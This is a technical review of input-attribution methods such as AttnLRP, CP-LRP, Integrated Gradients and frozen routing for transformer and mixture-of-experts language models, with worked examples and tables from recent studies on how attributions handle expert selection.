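| Method | BERT-base | GPT-2 XL | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALTI-Logit | not tested | 0.852 | 0.557 |
| CP-LRP | 0.637 | 0.754 | 0.622 |
| AttnLRP | 0.705 | 0.658 | 0.764 |
| Gradient size | 0.718 | 0.546 | 0.311 |
| Gradient × input | 0.316 | 0.408 | 0.413 |
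| Random | 0.149 | 0.360 | 0.326 |

AttnLRP is clearly best on Llama but third on GPT-2, and on BERT-base the size of the gradient alone does slightly better. The rankings differ in the same way between the smaller Llama and GPT-2 models. The paper doesn't explain this. GPT-2's negative logits are probably not the cause, because any shift common to all logits cancels in the difference between two of them. Another limitation is that the test measures plausibility rather than faithfulness.

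The reference answers in such tests can be wrong. An earlier evaluation of ALTI-Logit took the first subject in each sentence as the correct one, even when it belonged to a different verb. Correcting this error raised the method's score on GPT-2 small from about 0.60 to 0.81.

### Does the order of multiplication matter?

In October 2025, You, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers*, raised a more basic objection. The half-and-half rule makes attributions depend on how a program groups its multiplications. The product 2 · 3 · 4 is 24 in any order, but the relevance is not:

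- Computed as (2 · 3) · 4, the final multiplication gives 12 to the 4 and 12 to the product 2 · 3, which then splits into 6 and 6. The scores are (6, 6, 12).
- Computed as 2 · (3 · 4), the final multiplication gives 12 to the 2, and the other two factors get 6 each. The scores are (12, 6, 6).

This violates implementation invariance, since both programs compute the same function. Leave-one-out gives every factor 24 in both programs, and Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline gives every factor 8. AttnLRP's general rule splits a product of N factors into N equal parts, so it would give a third answer, (8, 8, 8), for a program that multiplied all three numbers in a single step.

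You et al. tested how much this matters in a network by training a small image classifier on handwritten digits. They used linear attention, which omits the softmax, so a program can multiply queries by keys first or keys by values first and get the same output. The two versions shared their weights, yet their AttnLRP attributions correlated at only 0.79, and their correlations with leave-one-out were near zero (0.07 and −0.07). Integrated Gradients gave identical scores for both versions, but its correlation with leave-one-out was −0.37, so invariance alone does not guarantee agreement with leave-one-out.

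In ordinary attention, the softmax sits between the two products, so they cannot be regrouped. The experiment therefore proves that the defect can be large, but not that it affects AttnLRP as people run it on Llama or Qwen. For standard transformers, it shows most clearly that a 50–50 split is a convention that the model's function does not determine.

You and colleagues also compared the LRP variants on BERT-base, with short film-review sentences from the SST dataset and full reviews from IMDB:

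| Method | SST, correlation with leave-one-out | SST, area between curves | IMDB, correlation with leave-one-out | IMDB, area between curves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 1.00 | 0.78 | 1.00 | 3.14 |
| CP-LRP | 0.52 | 0.79 | 0.26 | 6.75 |
| AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.83 | 0.25 | 6.36 |
| Integrated Gradients | −0.05 | 0.12 | 0.00 | −0.72 |

On SST, CP-LRP correlates with leave-one-out far more strongly than AttnLRP does, but AttnLRP scores slightly higher on the deletion curves. On IMDB, the two methods' correlations with leave-one-out are nearly equal, and CP-LRP scores higher on the deletion curves.

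The correlation with leave-one-out is a weaker argument against AttnLRP than it seems, because on the curves the leave-one-out ranking did slightly worse than both LRP variants on SST and much worse on IMDB. Long reviews often repeat the same evidence, and leave-one-out undervalues repeated evidence.

AttnLRP's lead on the SST curves is equally weak evidence in its favour. When You and colleagues held the attention weights constant in every layer except the first, the area rose to 0.98. Changing the rule in the first layer alone moved the area by 0.19, nearly five times the gap between AttnLRP and CP-LRP. The study reports no standard errors for these figures.

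Holding the attention weights constant in only the last six of the twelve layers raised the correlation on SST from 0.22 to 0.55, but doing so in only the first six raised it to 0.29. So the disagreement with leave-one-out comes mostly from how AttnLRP treats attention weights in the later layers. You and colleagues suggest that this happens because the softmax looks flat when several attention scores are large and similar, so its local derivative is little help in predicting the effect of removing a token.

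They acknowledge that the study covers only a toy product, a small linear-attention network and BERT, which has about 110 million parameters and reads text in both directions. It tests no generative language model. They compute leave-one-out scores by hiding one token at a time with the attention mask, which may itself produce unusual inputs. Before computing correlations, they divide each set of scores by its sum. If the sum is negative for one method and positive for leave-one-out, this reverses the sign of the correlation, which could lower some of the averages. They think treating a whole attention block as one operation could reduce both problems, but they do not test this.

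AttnLRP beat CP-LRP by a wide margin on Llama 2, but CP-LRP did better in the subject–verb test on GPT-2. Each method takes a single backward pass, so an analyst can run both on the model in question and compare them with the same deletion test instead of choosing by reputation.

### Relevance for positions

A transformer also uses each token's position, but the rules so far give position no score of its own. *Revisiting LRP* (Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues, 2025) treats every input as a pair of token and position.

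In BERT and GPT-2, the model adds a position vector P to the token's embedding E, so the ε-rule can split the relevance of the sum between them. Counting only E's share breaks conservation. Llama instead uses rotary encoding, which rotates the queries and keys in every layer. Bakish and colleagues treat each rotation matrix as an additional input that receives half the relevance of the rotated query and half that of the rotated key. They then add the positive relevance of the token's embedding to that of its position in all layers.

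The gains over AttnLRP are consistent but mostly small. The scores below are areas under a perturbation curve, where higher is better. A second perturbation test gave similar differences.

| Model and task | AttnLRP | Positions only | Tokens and positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2-7b, film reviews | 0.779 | 0.771 | 0.796 |
| Llama 3-8B, multiple choice | 0.365 | 0.374 | 0.377 |
| Llama 3-8B, next word | 0.559 | 0.557 | 0.562 |

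Surprisingly, positions alone do about as well as AttnLRP. But positional relevance still depends on content, since it comes from the query and key of the token at that position. The gain also depends on how the method adds up the layers. Without separate positive totals for each layer, the film-review score fell from 0.796 to 0.759, below plain AttnLRP. For next-word prediction, an improvement of 0.003 hardly justifies a more complicated method. The positional rules make more sense when the question is about order or structure.

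### Rules for any computation graph

Patching works only for models whose code someone has already adapted. *Always Keep Your Promises* (Lee and Millan Arias, December 2025) presents DynamicLRP, a framework that instead attaches the rules to basic operations such as additions and matrix products. PyTorch, the most common library for training these models, records every operation of a forward pass in a graph to compute gradients. DynamicLRP goes backward through this graph and applies the matching rule at each operation.

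The difficulty is that the graph stores only what gradients require. The derivative of a + b is 1 for both inputs, so PyTorch has no reason to keep a and b, but LRP cannot divide the relevance without them. DynamicLRP deals with this in four steps:

1. At an addition with missing inputs, it creates a placeholder, called a Promise, and postpones the split.
2. It continues back through the graph until it reaches an operation that did store a usable value.
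3. It recomputes the missing inputs forward from that value.
4. It splits the relevance and applies the postponed rules along the path it has already covered.

Residual connections can stall this process when one branch is waiting for a value that lies beyond the point where the other branch is waiting. DynamicLRP then searches ahead of the normal order until it finds the value.

The framework's rules for 47 operations covered 31,440 of the 31,465 graph nodes in 15 models, including Llama, Qwen, speech models and Mamba, which is not a transformer. On an image transformer, it matched AttnLRP's faithfulness score of 1.46. It processed 9.7 images per second, compared with 6.0 for AttnLRP's own code, but needed 1.6 GB of memory instead of 0.96 GB. In question answering, the top-scored token fell inside the model's predicted answer in 97% of cases for RoBERTa-large and 99% for Flan-T5-large.

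Coverage means only that a rule exists for each operation. The largest language model in the attribution tests had 780 million parameters, and those tests checked the location of the top token rather than measuring a deletion curve. Reading the graph directly also does not resolve the objection raised by You and colleagues. If two programmers group the same product differently, PyTorch records two different graphs, and the half-and-half rule can assign different scores on each.

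## Carrying attribution through the expert router

Gradient methods and relevance propagation both work backward through the operations that produced an output, but the router's choice of k experts in a mixture-of-experts layer gives them no usable signal. A small change in the input usually leaves this choice unchanged, so its derivative is zero. Where the choice does change, the output can jump, and the derivative of the output is undefined at the jump.

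### Three routes through an expert layer

An expert layer computes y = Σ g_i(x)·E_i(x), where the sum covers the selected experts. The input x can affect y by changing what those experts output, by changing the gate weights on their outputs, or by changing which experts the router selects. For a fixed selection, the product rule gives

∂y/∂x = Σ g_i · ∂E_i/∂x + Σ E_i · ∂g_i/∂x

The first sum is the effect through the expert outputs, and the second is the effect through the gate weights. The formula has no term for the selection of experts.

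*Router Drift Control* (2026), a study of reinforcement learning on mixture-of-experts models, works out the gate-weight part for routers that apply a softmax to the logits z of the selected experts:

∂y/∂z_j = g_j · (E_j − y) if the router selected expert j, and 0 otherwise

Raising a selected expert's logit therefore pulls the layer's output, y, toward that expert's output. Suppose two selected experts output 4 and 2, and their logits are 1 and 0. The gate weights are then 0.731 and 0.269, and y is 3.462. The gradient for the first logit is 0.731 × (4 − 3.462), or about 0.393. Suppose also that a third expert, which would have output 10, narrowly missed selection with a logit of −0.01. The gradient for its logit is 0. But if its logit rose by slightly more than 0.01, it would replace the second expert, and y would jump from 3.46 to 5.61.

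Tran Huu, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric and Stochastic Analysis of Discontinuities in Sparse Mixture-of-Experts*, studied where such jumps occur. The possible inputs to an expert layer fall into regions, each with its own set of experts. The layer is smooth inside each region and can jump only at a boundary, where a selected and an unselected expert have equal scores. A randomly chosen input almost never lies exactly on a boundary, but an input that drifts at random is certain to reach one eventually, and the first one it meets almost surely involves a tie between just two experts. This theorem does not directly cover Integrated Gradients, which follows a straight path rather than a random one. Still, that path has many chances to cross a boundary, because it runs all the way from the baseline to the real prompt and each token has its own boundaries in each expert layer.

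The choice of experts also affects the prediction. In *When Are Experts Misrouted?*, Yoon, Wang and colleagues (2026) kept four trained models fixed and compared the router's choices with sampled alternatives that used the same amount of computation. On the uncertain tokens that decide hard reasoning problems, some alternatives consistently gave the next token a higher probability. Training had not corrected the router's choices because the language-modelling loss evaluates only the experts that ran. Gradient-based attribution has the same limitation.

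### Backpropagation, straight-through estimators and frozen routing

An ordinary backward pass treats the router's selection of experts as a constant. It propagates gradients through the selected experts and their gate weights but assigns no attribution to the selection itself.

A straight-through estimator is a training technique that keeps the hard selection in the forward pass but differentiates a smoother substitute in the backward pass. *Preserving Long-Tailed Expert Information in Mixture-of-Experts Tuning* (He, Ding and colleagues, 2026) describes DenseMixer, a fine-tuning method that uses a straight-through estimator to approximate updates for inactive experts. In the example above, if the substitute is a softmax over all three experts, the third logit gets a gradient of about 1.09 instead of 0. The positive sign correctly indicates that the third expert would raise the output, but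 the size matches neither the true slope at this input, which is 0, nor the jump at the tie, which is 2.15. Computing this gradient also requires running an expert that the model skipped.

The estimator's gradients are biased, as He and colleagues point out, yet fine-tuning Qwen1.5-MoE with DenseMixer gave an average score of 60.0 on seven arithmetic benchmarks, compared with 56.4 for ordinary fine-tuning. This result is no evidence that the same gradients would explain an output well. Biased gradients can still improve a model over many training steps, but an attribution has to describe the model as it is.

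Frozen routing records the experts selected on the original input and reuses them whenever the method runs the model on a changed input. The gate weights can still vary. Nguyen's implementation saves the indices of the selected experts during the first forward pass and substitutes them at every later step.

Freezing the expert selection doesn't change the scores from saliency, gradient × input or relevance propagation, because these methods run the model only on the real input and the backward pass already treats the selection as a constant. Freezing matters for Integrated Gradients, SmoothGrad and deletion tests, which run the model on other inputs. The early layers of DeepSeek-V4 choose experts by token ID, so they don't need freezing as long as only the embeddings change.

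### The jump that Integrated Gradients leaves out

Suppose a layer has a single input x and two experts, and runs only one expert at a time. Below x = 0.5, the router picks expert A, which outputs x. Above 0.5, it picks expert B, which outputs 3x. As x goes from 0 to 1, the output rises from 0 to 3. Integrated Gradients averages a slope of 1 over the first half of the path and a slope of 3 over the second half, so it returns 2. The missing 1 is the jump in output from 0.5 to 1.5 at x = 0.5, which the slopes on either side don't include.

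More steps do not help. When B handles the tie, the estimate falls from 2.2 with 10 steps to 2.02 with 100, approaching 2 rather than 3. SmoothGrad also misses the jump because it too averages gradients. Leave-one-out includes the jump because it compares outputs directly.

Freezing expert B gives a slope of 3 along the whole path and a score of 3. The total is now right, but it belongs to the function 3x. Half of the score comes from B's behaviour below 0.5, where the model never uses B. That the totals match is also a coincidence of this example, since both experts output 0 at x = 0. If expert A output x + 2 instead, they would differ:

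| Expert A outputs | Real change in output | Integrated Gradients, routing recomputed | Integrated Gradients, B frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| x + 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

An analyst can recover the difference with one extra forward pass. Let f be the ordinary model, f_B the model with frozen routing and x′ the baseline. The two models agree on the real input, so

f(x) − f(x′) = [f(x) − f_B(x′)] + [f_B(x′) − f(x′)]

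Frozen Integrated Gradients divides the first bracket among the inputs. The second bracket is a single number that measures the effect of using the real input's experts at the baseline instead of the baseline's own. For the second row of the table, the equation is 1 = 3 + (0 − 2). With an all-zero baseline, a transformer without bias terms gives all-zero logits whichever experts run, so the second bracket is 0. It can be large when the baseline consists of end-of-sequence tokens, or when part of the text keeps its real embeddings. If it is large, the frozen scores leave out a large part of the change in output.

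Another option is to let the router switch experts along the path and add back the jumps in output that the integral misses. *Generalized Integrated Gradients* (Merrill, Ward and colleagues, 2019) does this for credit-scoring models that combine decision trees with neural networks. It integrates gradients along the smooth pieces of the path, measures each jump separately, and divides it among the inputs according to the direction perpendicular to the boundary. Suppose two inputs both rise from 0 to 1, and the router switches experts where 3x₁ + x₂ = 2. Replacing the jump with a steep ramp across this boundary gives x₁ three quarters of the jump and x₂ one quarter.

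This division is less certain for a router than for a decision tree. A tree splits on one variable at a time, so each boundary is perpendicular to one axis. Merrill and colleagues prove that their division is the only one that satisfies their axioms, but the proof does not extend to slanted boundaries. A router's boundaries are generally slanted because its scores depend on every entry of the token's vector. Differently shaped ramps would divide the same jump differently. In a deep model, the analyst would also have to find every switch along the path, for every token and layer.

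Smoothing the router itself would remove the jumps. Tran Huu and colleagues do this by gradually blending in an unselected expert as its score approaches the threshold. In a small image model with 32 experts, the smoothed version kept the original weights and did not jump at a boundary where the original did. But near the boundaries the smoothed version is a different model that runs extra experts, so its attributions explain the deployed model only approximately.

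### Relevance through the gate weights

Relevance propagation through an expert layer also requires deciding how much relevance to assign to the gate weights. AttnLRP treats g_i·E_i, the gate weight times the expert output, like any other product and assigns half of its relevance to each factor. CP-LRP, as Achtibat and colleagues adapt it to expert layers, treats the gate weights as constants and assigns all the relevance to the expert outputs.

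Return to the two experts with outputs 4 and 2, logits 1 and 0, and a layer output of 3.462. Under AttnLRP, the expert outputs receive 1.731 in total. The gate weights receive the other 1.731, of which 1.462 goes to the first and 0.269 to the second. AttnLRP's softmax rule then gives the first logit

1 × (1.462 − 0.731 × 1.731) ≈ 0.197

The second logit is 0, so it receives nothing.

| Recipient | CP-LRP | AttnLRP |
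|---|---|---|
| Expert outputs | 3.462 | 1.731 |
| Router logits | 0 | 0.197 |
| Constant in the softmax | 0 | 1.534 |

So only about 11% of the gate weights' relevance reaches the router logits, and through them the token's vector. For two experts, the amount has a simple form:

R_router = ½ · (z₁ − z₂) · g₁g₂ · (E₁ − E₂)

The last factor is sensible because it gives the router no relevance when both selected experts output the same value, in which case their weighting makes no difference. The product g₁g₂ is less desirable because it shrinks as the router becomes more confident. With logits of 5 and 0, the router would receive only 0.033. Unselected experts do not appear in the formula, so even this small amount of relevance describes how the router weighted the selected experts, not why it selected them.

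If a layer selects a single expert before applying the softmax, the softmax has only one logit to normalise, so the gate weight is always 1. The softmax rule then gives z × (R − 1 × R) = 0, and the gradient g(E − y) is also 0 because y equals E. The router therefore receives no attribution, even if the token's content strongly determined which expert ran.

*MASKerade* (2026), which converts ordinary models into mixture-of-experts models, avoids this by computing the softmax over all experts first and using the selected expert's probability as its gate weight. In the example, selecting only the first expert would then give an output of 0.731 × 4, or 2.924, of which the router logits would receive 0.393. When two or more experts are selected, *MASKerade* rescales their probabilities to sum to 1, which gives the same weights as a softmax after selection. Models differ in whether they rescale,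 according to *Cross-Entropy Guided Routing in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* (Nahshan, Daniel and colleagues, 2026). Without rescaling, an unselected expert's logit does get a gradient, because raising it lowers the probabilities of all the selected experts. An analyst should therefore check the model's routing code before interpreting a router score of zero.

### AttnLRP on Mixtral

Achtibat and colleagues tested the routing rule on Mixtral 8x7b, which selects two experts per token and applies the softmax afterwards, as in the example. They began with CP-LRP in every layer and switched to AttnLRP's rules one part at a time. The scores come from the answer-location test on SQuAD v2:

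| Rules | Top token inside the answer | Overlap with the answer |
|---|---|---|
| CP-LRP everywhere | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| AttnLRP in attention | 0.70 | 0.53 |
| AttnLRP in feedforward blocks as well | 0.78 | 0.57 |
| AttnLRP in routing as well | 0.96 | 0.72 |

The routing rule adds 18 percentage points, almost as much as the attention rules. But this test measures plausibility, and a method can do well on it without handling the experts correctly. Gradient-weighted attention rollout has no rule for expert layers and builds its scores only from attention weights and their gradients, yet its top token was inside the answer 91% of the time. AtMan, which suppresses attention to one token at a time and measures the effect, scored 0.86 and had better overlap than AttnLRP (0.83 against 0.72).

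It is also unclear why the routing rule helps. In the worked example, it mainly halves the relevance that passes through the experts, while very little reaches the router. The residual connection, which bypasses the experts, then counts for relatively more. The improvement on Mixtral could come from this shift rather than from anything the router contributes. Halving the experts' relevance while sending none to the router would separate the two explanations, but the ablation does not include that variant.

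The experiment used Mixtral with its linear weights compressed to 4 bits and its computations run at 16 bits, so the scores explain the compressed model. Rounding the weights can change close routing decisions, so the full-precision model might use different experts for some tokens. Achtibat and colleagues list the effect of such compression on attributions as an open question. They also kept only the questions that Mixtral answered correctly, so the result provides little evidence about wrong answers, which are often the ones people want to explain.

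### Completeness on OLMoE

In May 2026, Nguyen measured how much the missing jumps matter for Integrated Gradients on the language model OLMoE-1B-7B, using 60 factual questions and an all-zero baseline. Nguyen ran the experiment once with the router free to reselect experts at each step and once with frozen routing, and measured the completeness residual in each case. This residual is the difference between the sum of the scores and the actual change in the logit, as a percentage of that change. It can exceed 100% when a rough estimate of the integral overshoots.

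With recomputed routing, the median residual was 56% at 20 steps, 121% at 50 and 47% at 200. With frozen routing, it fell smoothly from 37% at 50 steps to 17% at 200. Frozen routing gave the lower residual on all 60 questions at 50 steps and on 57 at 200.

These results show that the selection is a major source of the error, but jumps alone would not make the residual rise and fall like this. In the two-expert example, the residual settles at one third as the number of steps grows. On OLMoE it had not settled by 200 steps, so part of the error probably comes from steep gradients that the sampled points capture poorly. That would also help explain why the residual is still 17% when the selection is frozen. Rounding could also contribute, since the experiment ran at 16-bit precision.

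Nguyen also ran small pilots on Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B and Mixtral-8x7B. With recomputed routing, the residuals on both models were again large and erratic. Freezing the routing changed the residuals substantially but did not make them consistently low. On some other architectures, the residual was stable with recomputed routing and close to zero with frozen routing. Freezing therefore does not guarantee an accurate total, and an analyst should measure the residual on the model being explained.

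Despite the poor total, the rankings still beat random orders on most target tokens in the OLMoE deletion and insertion tests. However, random order is a weak baseline, and Nguyen does not compare the rankings from frozen and recomputed routing on these tests. The evidence for freezing is that it makes the total more accurate, but it remains unclear whether it also improves the order of the tokens.

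### Newer evidence from expert replacement

In November 2026, Xu, Zhang and colleagues studied the same problem in *Understanding MoE Decisions Beyond Gradients*, using two larger models, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Gemma4-26B-A4B. They changed experts rather than input tokens, replacing one selected expert in each of one to three layers at the last position of a multiple-choice prompt. They measured how the correct answer's logit changed relative to that of its strongest competitor, then checked how well derivatives had predicted the change.

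The replacement changes the input to later layers, whose routers may then select different experts. To find out how much this matters, Xu and colleagues repeated the interventions on 24 questions with the later experts fixed to the original selection and their gate weights free to vary. The table shows the average prediction error in logits, with derivatives sampled at five points between the original and the replacement:

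| Later expert layers | Qwen3.6 | Gemma4 |
|---|---|---|
| Router free to reselect | 0.0553 | 0.1215 |
| Original experts fixed | 0.000249 | 0.001385 |

Fixing the experts cut the error by a factor of about 220 on Qwen and 90 on Gemma, and reduced it on every question. The effects kept more than 90% of their average size, so the error did not fall simply because the effects had shrunk. With the routers free, increasing the number of samples from 5 to 20 on a smaller set of interventions left the error on Qwen at about 0.0569 and lowered the error on Gemma by only about 1.5%.

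This is cleaner evidence that expert switching causes the error than the OLMoE experiment provides. However, replacing up to three experts at one position disturbs a model far less than scaling every embedding down to zero, and these experiments ran at 32-bit precision. The near-zero errors also apply only to predictions about the model with fixed experts. They do not show that freezing the experts would predict what the ordinary model does, because its routers can still switch experts.

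To predict the ordinary model's behaviour, Xu and colleagues add an estimate of the switching effect to the derivatives:

1. Run the unmodified model and record the router scores and expert outputs, including the outputs of candidate experts that the router did not select.
2. Compute how strongly each expert layer's output affects later router scores and the final answer.
3. For a given replacement, estimate the changes in later router scores layer by layer, and apply the model's own selection rule to see which experts would switch.
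4. Estimate the effect on the answer once with these switches and once without them, and add the difference to the derivative-based prediction.

Across 158 questions from three benchmarks, including the switches reduced the error by 60–63% on Qwen and by 22–47% on Gemma compared with five derivative samples. It also changed which interventions looked important. On Qwen, the method found 79% of the five most influential expert combinations, compared with 63% for derivatives alone. On Gemma, the gain from 78% to 83% was only slightly larger than its standard error.

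In its current form, the method takes more computation than making the replacement and running the model, so it is not a practical shortcut. Earlier runs at 16-bit precision, which is closer to how people usually run these models, showed smaller gains. The method predicts the effects of changing experts but does not assign scores to input tokens.

### When to freeze the routing

Freezing the routing is useful for studying how the prompt produced an output through the experts that ran. For example, an analyst might ask which source sentences contributed to the wrong name in the summary through those experts. Integrated Gradients with frozen routing is a reasonable choice for this question, as long as the baseline output is also computed with the routing frozen and the deletion test keeps the same experts.

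The result should be stated with this condition. *Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models* (2026) does this when measuring what one expert contributes to recalling a fact. It removes the expert's output without letting the router pick a replacement or rescale the other gate weights, and calls the results "conditional fixed-routing quantities". For a token, the equivalent would be to say that the token raised the logit by 2, given the experts selected on the original prompt.

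To find out what the model would have done without a sentence, the analyst should leave the router free to choose different experts. Gradients work poorly here because they leave out the jumps that occur when the selection of experts changes, so the analyst should remove the sentence and run the model again. Doing this for every sentence of a long document may take too long. A workable compromise is to rank the sentences with frozen routing and then remove the top few with the router free. If the logit falls much more or less than it does in the same test with frozen routing, the sentence also affected the logit by changing which experts were selected.

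Explaining a change in expert selection requires a different target score: the margin between an expert's router score and the score needed for selection. Selection is discrete, but this margin is continuous, so any of the gradient methods can attribute it to the prompt. *RouterInterp* (2026) instead estimates how removing a feature of the model's internal state would affect whether the router selects a given expert.

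## Attributing an output to experts and explaining their selection

Token scores show which words mattered, but not which experts produced the output or why the router selected them. An analyst can measure each expert's contribution by scoring experts instead of tokens, still using a token's logit or probability as the target. To explain the router's choice, the analyst uses a router score, or the margin between two router scores, as the target instead.

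### What an expert adds to the output

The vector that an expert adds to the residual stream, g_j·E_j, is a better starting point for measuring its importance than the gate weight alone. The gate weight multiplies the expert's output, but Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026) point out in *The Expert Strikes Back* that a selected expert may output a vector close to zero, in which case it does almost nothing at any gate weight. Direct logit attribution treats the final normalisation as linear and takes the dot product of g_j·E_j with the target token's column of the unembedding matrix. The resulting scores are approximately additive across experts.

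The cross-level algorithm of Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding Knowledge Attribution in Mixture-of-Experts*, scores the individual neurons inside each expert:

I = log p(w | u + g_j v) − log p(w | u)

Here w is the target token, u is the residual vector just before the expert layer, v is the vector that one neuron contributes to expert j's output, and g_j is the gate weight. The method computes each probability by applying the unembedding matrix and softmax directly to the vector, as if there were no later layers. If u alone gives "Ottawa" a probability of 2% and adding g_j v raises it to 5%, the neuron scores log(5/2), or about 0.92. The method scores attention and ordinary feedforward neurons with the same kind of formula, but without the gate weight. Li, Wang and colleagues rank experts for a type of fact by counting how many of the 100 highest-scoring neurons each expert contains.

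They applied the algorithm to three mixture-of-experts models and three dense ones, using factual prompts such as "The capital of Canada is the city of". Their abstract credits the expert models with 31% higher efficiency per layer, where efficiency is the total feedforward score divided by the number of layers:

| Model | Layers | Total feedforward score | Score per layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-MoE | 24 | 7.36 | 0.307 |
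| Qwen1.5-7B (dense) | 32 | 6.49 | 0.203 |
| OLMoE | 16 | 4.98 | 0.311 |
| Llama-7B (dense) | 32 | 5.16 | 0.161 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 32 | 6.79 | 0.212 |
| Mistral-7B (dense) | 32 | 6.74 | 0.211 |

OLMoE has the lowest total but the highest score per layer, because it has only 16 layers. Mixtral and Mistral have the same depth and score almost the same. The advantage therefore seems to come largely from having fewer layers rather than from having experts.

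Li, Wang and colleagues also describe a pattern of "mid-activation, late-amplification". In Qwen1.5-MoE, the first 13 layers account for 6.1% of the total score, layers 14 to 19 for 43.5%, and the last five for 50.4%. The method may exaggerate this pattern, because its scores leave out the indirect effects that early experts have through later layers.

Researchers also disagree about whether a whole expert is a sensible unit to score. Herbst and colleagues trained simple classifiers to detect 58 concepts, such as parts of speech, from neuron activations in 12 models. The classifiers often needed only one neuron in mixture-of-experts models but usually needed several in dense models. The comparison somewhat favours mixture-of-experts models, because it takes the best result from a search over every expert in every layer. Herbst and colleagues conclude that experts perform narrow tasks, such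 as closing brackets in LaTeX, and that analysts can interpret each expert as a whole.

*Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (2026) gives evidence for attributing outputs to units smaller than an expert. It compares the sets of neurons that matter in different subject domains and calculates how much these sets would overlap if only the routing changed between domains. The actual overlap was lower in all 24 configurations tested. One score per expert can therefore hide that an expert uses different neurons for different subjects.

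### Restoring a block and restoring an expert

The scores so far come from an ordinary run of the model. *Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models*, from June 2026, tests experts by intervening:

1. Run a prompt such as "Virginia State Route 33 is located in" and record the logit of "Virginia" minus that of a wrong answer, "Milan".
2. Add random noise to the embeddings of the subject, which lowers this difference.
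3. Run the noisy prompt again, but restore the expert layer's original output at the last position. The rise in the logit difference is the rescue.
4. Repeat the third step, restoring only one expert's part of the output.

Restoring the whole block cannot identify an expert, because the block's output is a sum of expert outputs. A rescue of 0.9 could come from one expert that supplies all of it or from eight that supply a little over 0.1 each.

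For each model, the researchers used 128 facts to choose a layer and an expert, then tested both on another 128. An expert was eligible only if it was active for at least half of the first 128 facts.

| | Qwen3-30B-A3B | Mixtral-8x7B |
|---|---|---|
| Layer and expert | Layer 44, expert 69 | Layer 19, expert 6 |
| Rescue from the whole block | 0.901 | 0.457 |
| Rescue from the expert alone | 0.463 | 0.099 |
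| Expert's lead over other active experts in the layer | 0.400 | −0.175 |

The Qwen expert supplies about half of the block's rescue and far more than the average active expert beside it. Its effect also depends on the particular fact, since restoring its output from a different fact gave a rescue of −0.032. Restoring the expert made the correct answer more likely in 67% of cases, but never made it the model's top prediction. The expert is specific compared with its neighbours on factual prompts, but the researchers did not test it on other tasks, so the experiment cannot establish whether it is dedicated to factual recall.

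In Mixtral, the chosen expert did worse than the other active experts. The pair of experts that the router selected on the clean prompt seems to be a better unit than the single expert. Restoring this pair gave 0.303 more rescue than restoring random pairs from the same layer. This is a weak comparison, because a random pair usually includes an expert that ran in neither the clean nor the noisy pass, and the method assigns such an expert an effect of zero. The advantage over other pairs of experts that had run in one of the two passes was 0.176 in the 70 cases that allowed this comparison.

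Li, Wang and colleagues also intervened, by blocking the ten experts that contained the most high-scoring neurons for each type of fact. They measured the mean reciprocal rank of the correct answer:

| Type of fact | Qwen1.5-MoE, before and after | OLMoE, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Birthplace | 0.85, 0.81 | 0.82, 0.60 |
| Capital city | 0.71, 0.40 | 1.00, 0.76 |
| Language | 0.94, 0.92 | 0.96, 0.68 |
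| Fruit colour | 0.74, 0.60 | 0.76, 0.41 |
| Object category | 0.83, 0.79 | 0.80, 0.66 |

The abstract gives a 76% drop for OLMoE, but on capital cities its score fell *to* 0.76, a drop of 24%. Qwen1.5-MoE dropped 44% on the same task. OLMoE lost more than Qwen1.5-MoE on the other four types of fact, which partly supports the paper's view that deeper models with shared experts are more robust. But these are only two models, and they differ in many other ways. The table also doesn't include a comparison with blocking ten random experts, so it does not show how much of the damage depended on choosing high-scoring ones.

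### Do routing statistics predict importance?

Interventions are slow, so developers who prune a model, meaning that they remove experts to make it smaller, usually rank experts by statistics from ordinary runs. Engmann, Adriano and Giese (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, tested whether four such statistics predict what happens when an expert is removed:

- how often the router selects the expert
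- the size of its activations
- its average gate weight when selected
- how much its activations vary

The audit covered OLMoE, Qwen1.5-MoE and DeepSeek-V2-Lite. At each of 200 token positions, Engmann and colleagues ranked the active experts by one statistic. They removed only the top-ranked expert, then only the bottom-ranked one, and compared the increases in the model's loss on the next token. If the statistic works, removing the top expert should increase the loss more. They ran this test for each of four statistics at five layers in each model, 60 combinations in all.

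They report the results as Cohen's d, which here is the average difference in damage divided by the standard deviation of the differences. None of the 60 combinations met their criterion, which required a t-test to pass a threshold corrected for multiple comparisons and a rank-based test to agree. All the effects were below d = 0.23. Engmann and colleagues' workshop abstract gives a smaller upper limit of 0.17, but the full paper contradicts it. For the variability of activations in Qwen1.5-MoE's last layer, the confidence interval runs from 0.08 to 0.36, so the estimate must be about 0.22.

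The one exception came from a control experiment that ranked experts by their gate weights for the token being tested, rather than by a statistic averaged over many texts. In OLMoE's last layer, this ranking predicted the damage (d = 0.231, p = 0.0013). If the differences were normally distributed, the expert with the larger weight would matter more for about 59% of tokens. The ranking failed in OLMoE's four other tested layers and in all the tested layers of the other two models. It also can't guide pruning in advance, because the weights exist only once the model has processed the token. An attribution can use these weights, but the audit gives little reason to rely on them outside that one layer.

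The exception (0.231) is only slightly larger than the Qwen1.5-MoE result (about 0.22), which Engmann and colleagues treat as noise because the rank-based test gave p = 0.036. With 200 positions, the intervals extend about 0.14 on either side of each estimate. The audit therefore cannot rule out small effects, and Engmann and colleagues claim only that none of the statistics is reliably useful.

Redundancy explains much of the result. In the OLMoE layers tested between 0 and 9, removing seven of a token's eight experts in one layer raised the loss by less than 0.083 nats on average. In the last layer, removing two raised it by 0.155 and removing seven by 0.431. A ranking of experts cannot predict differences in damage in layers where almost any removal is harmless. Engmann and colleagues argue that this is also why pruning by these statistics often works, since a random choice would do about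 as well in such layers.

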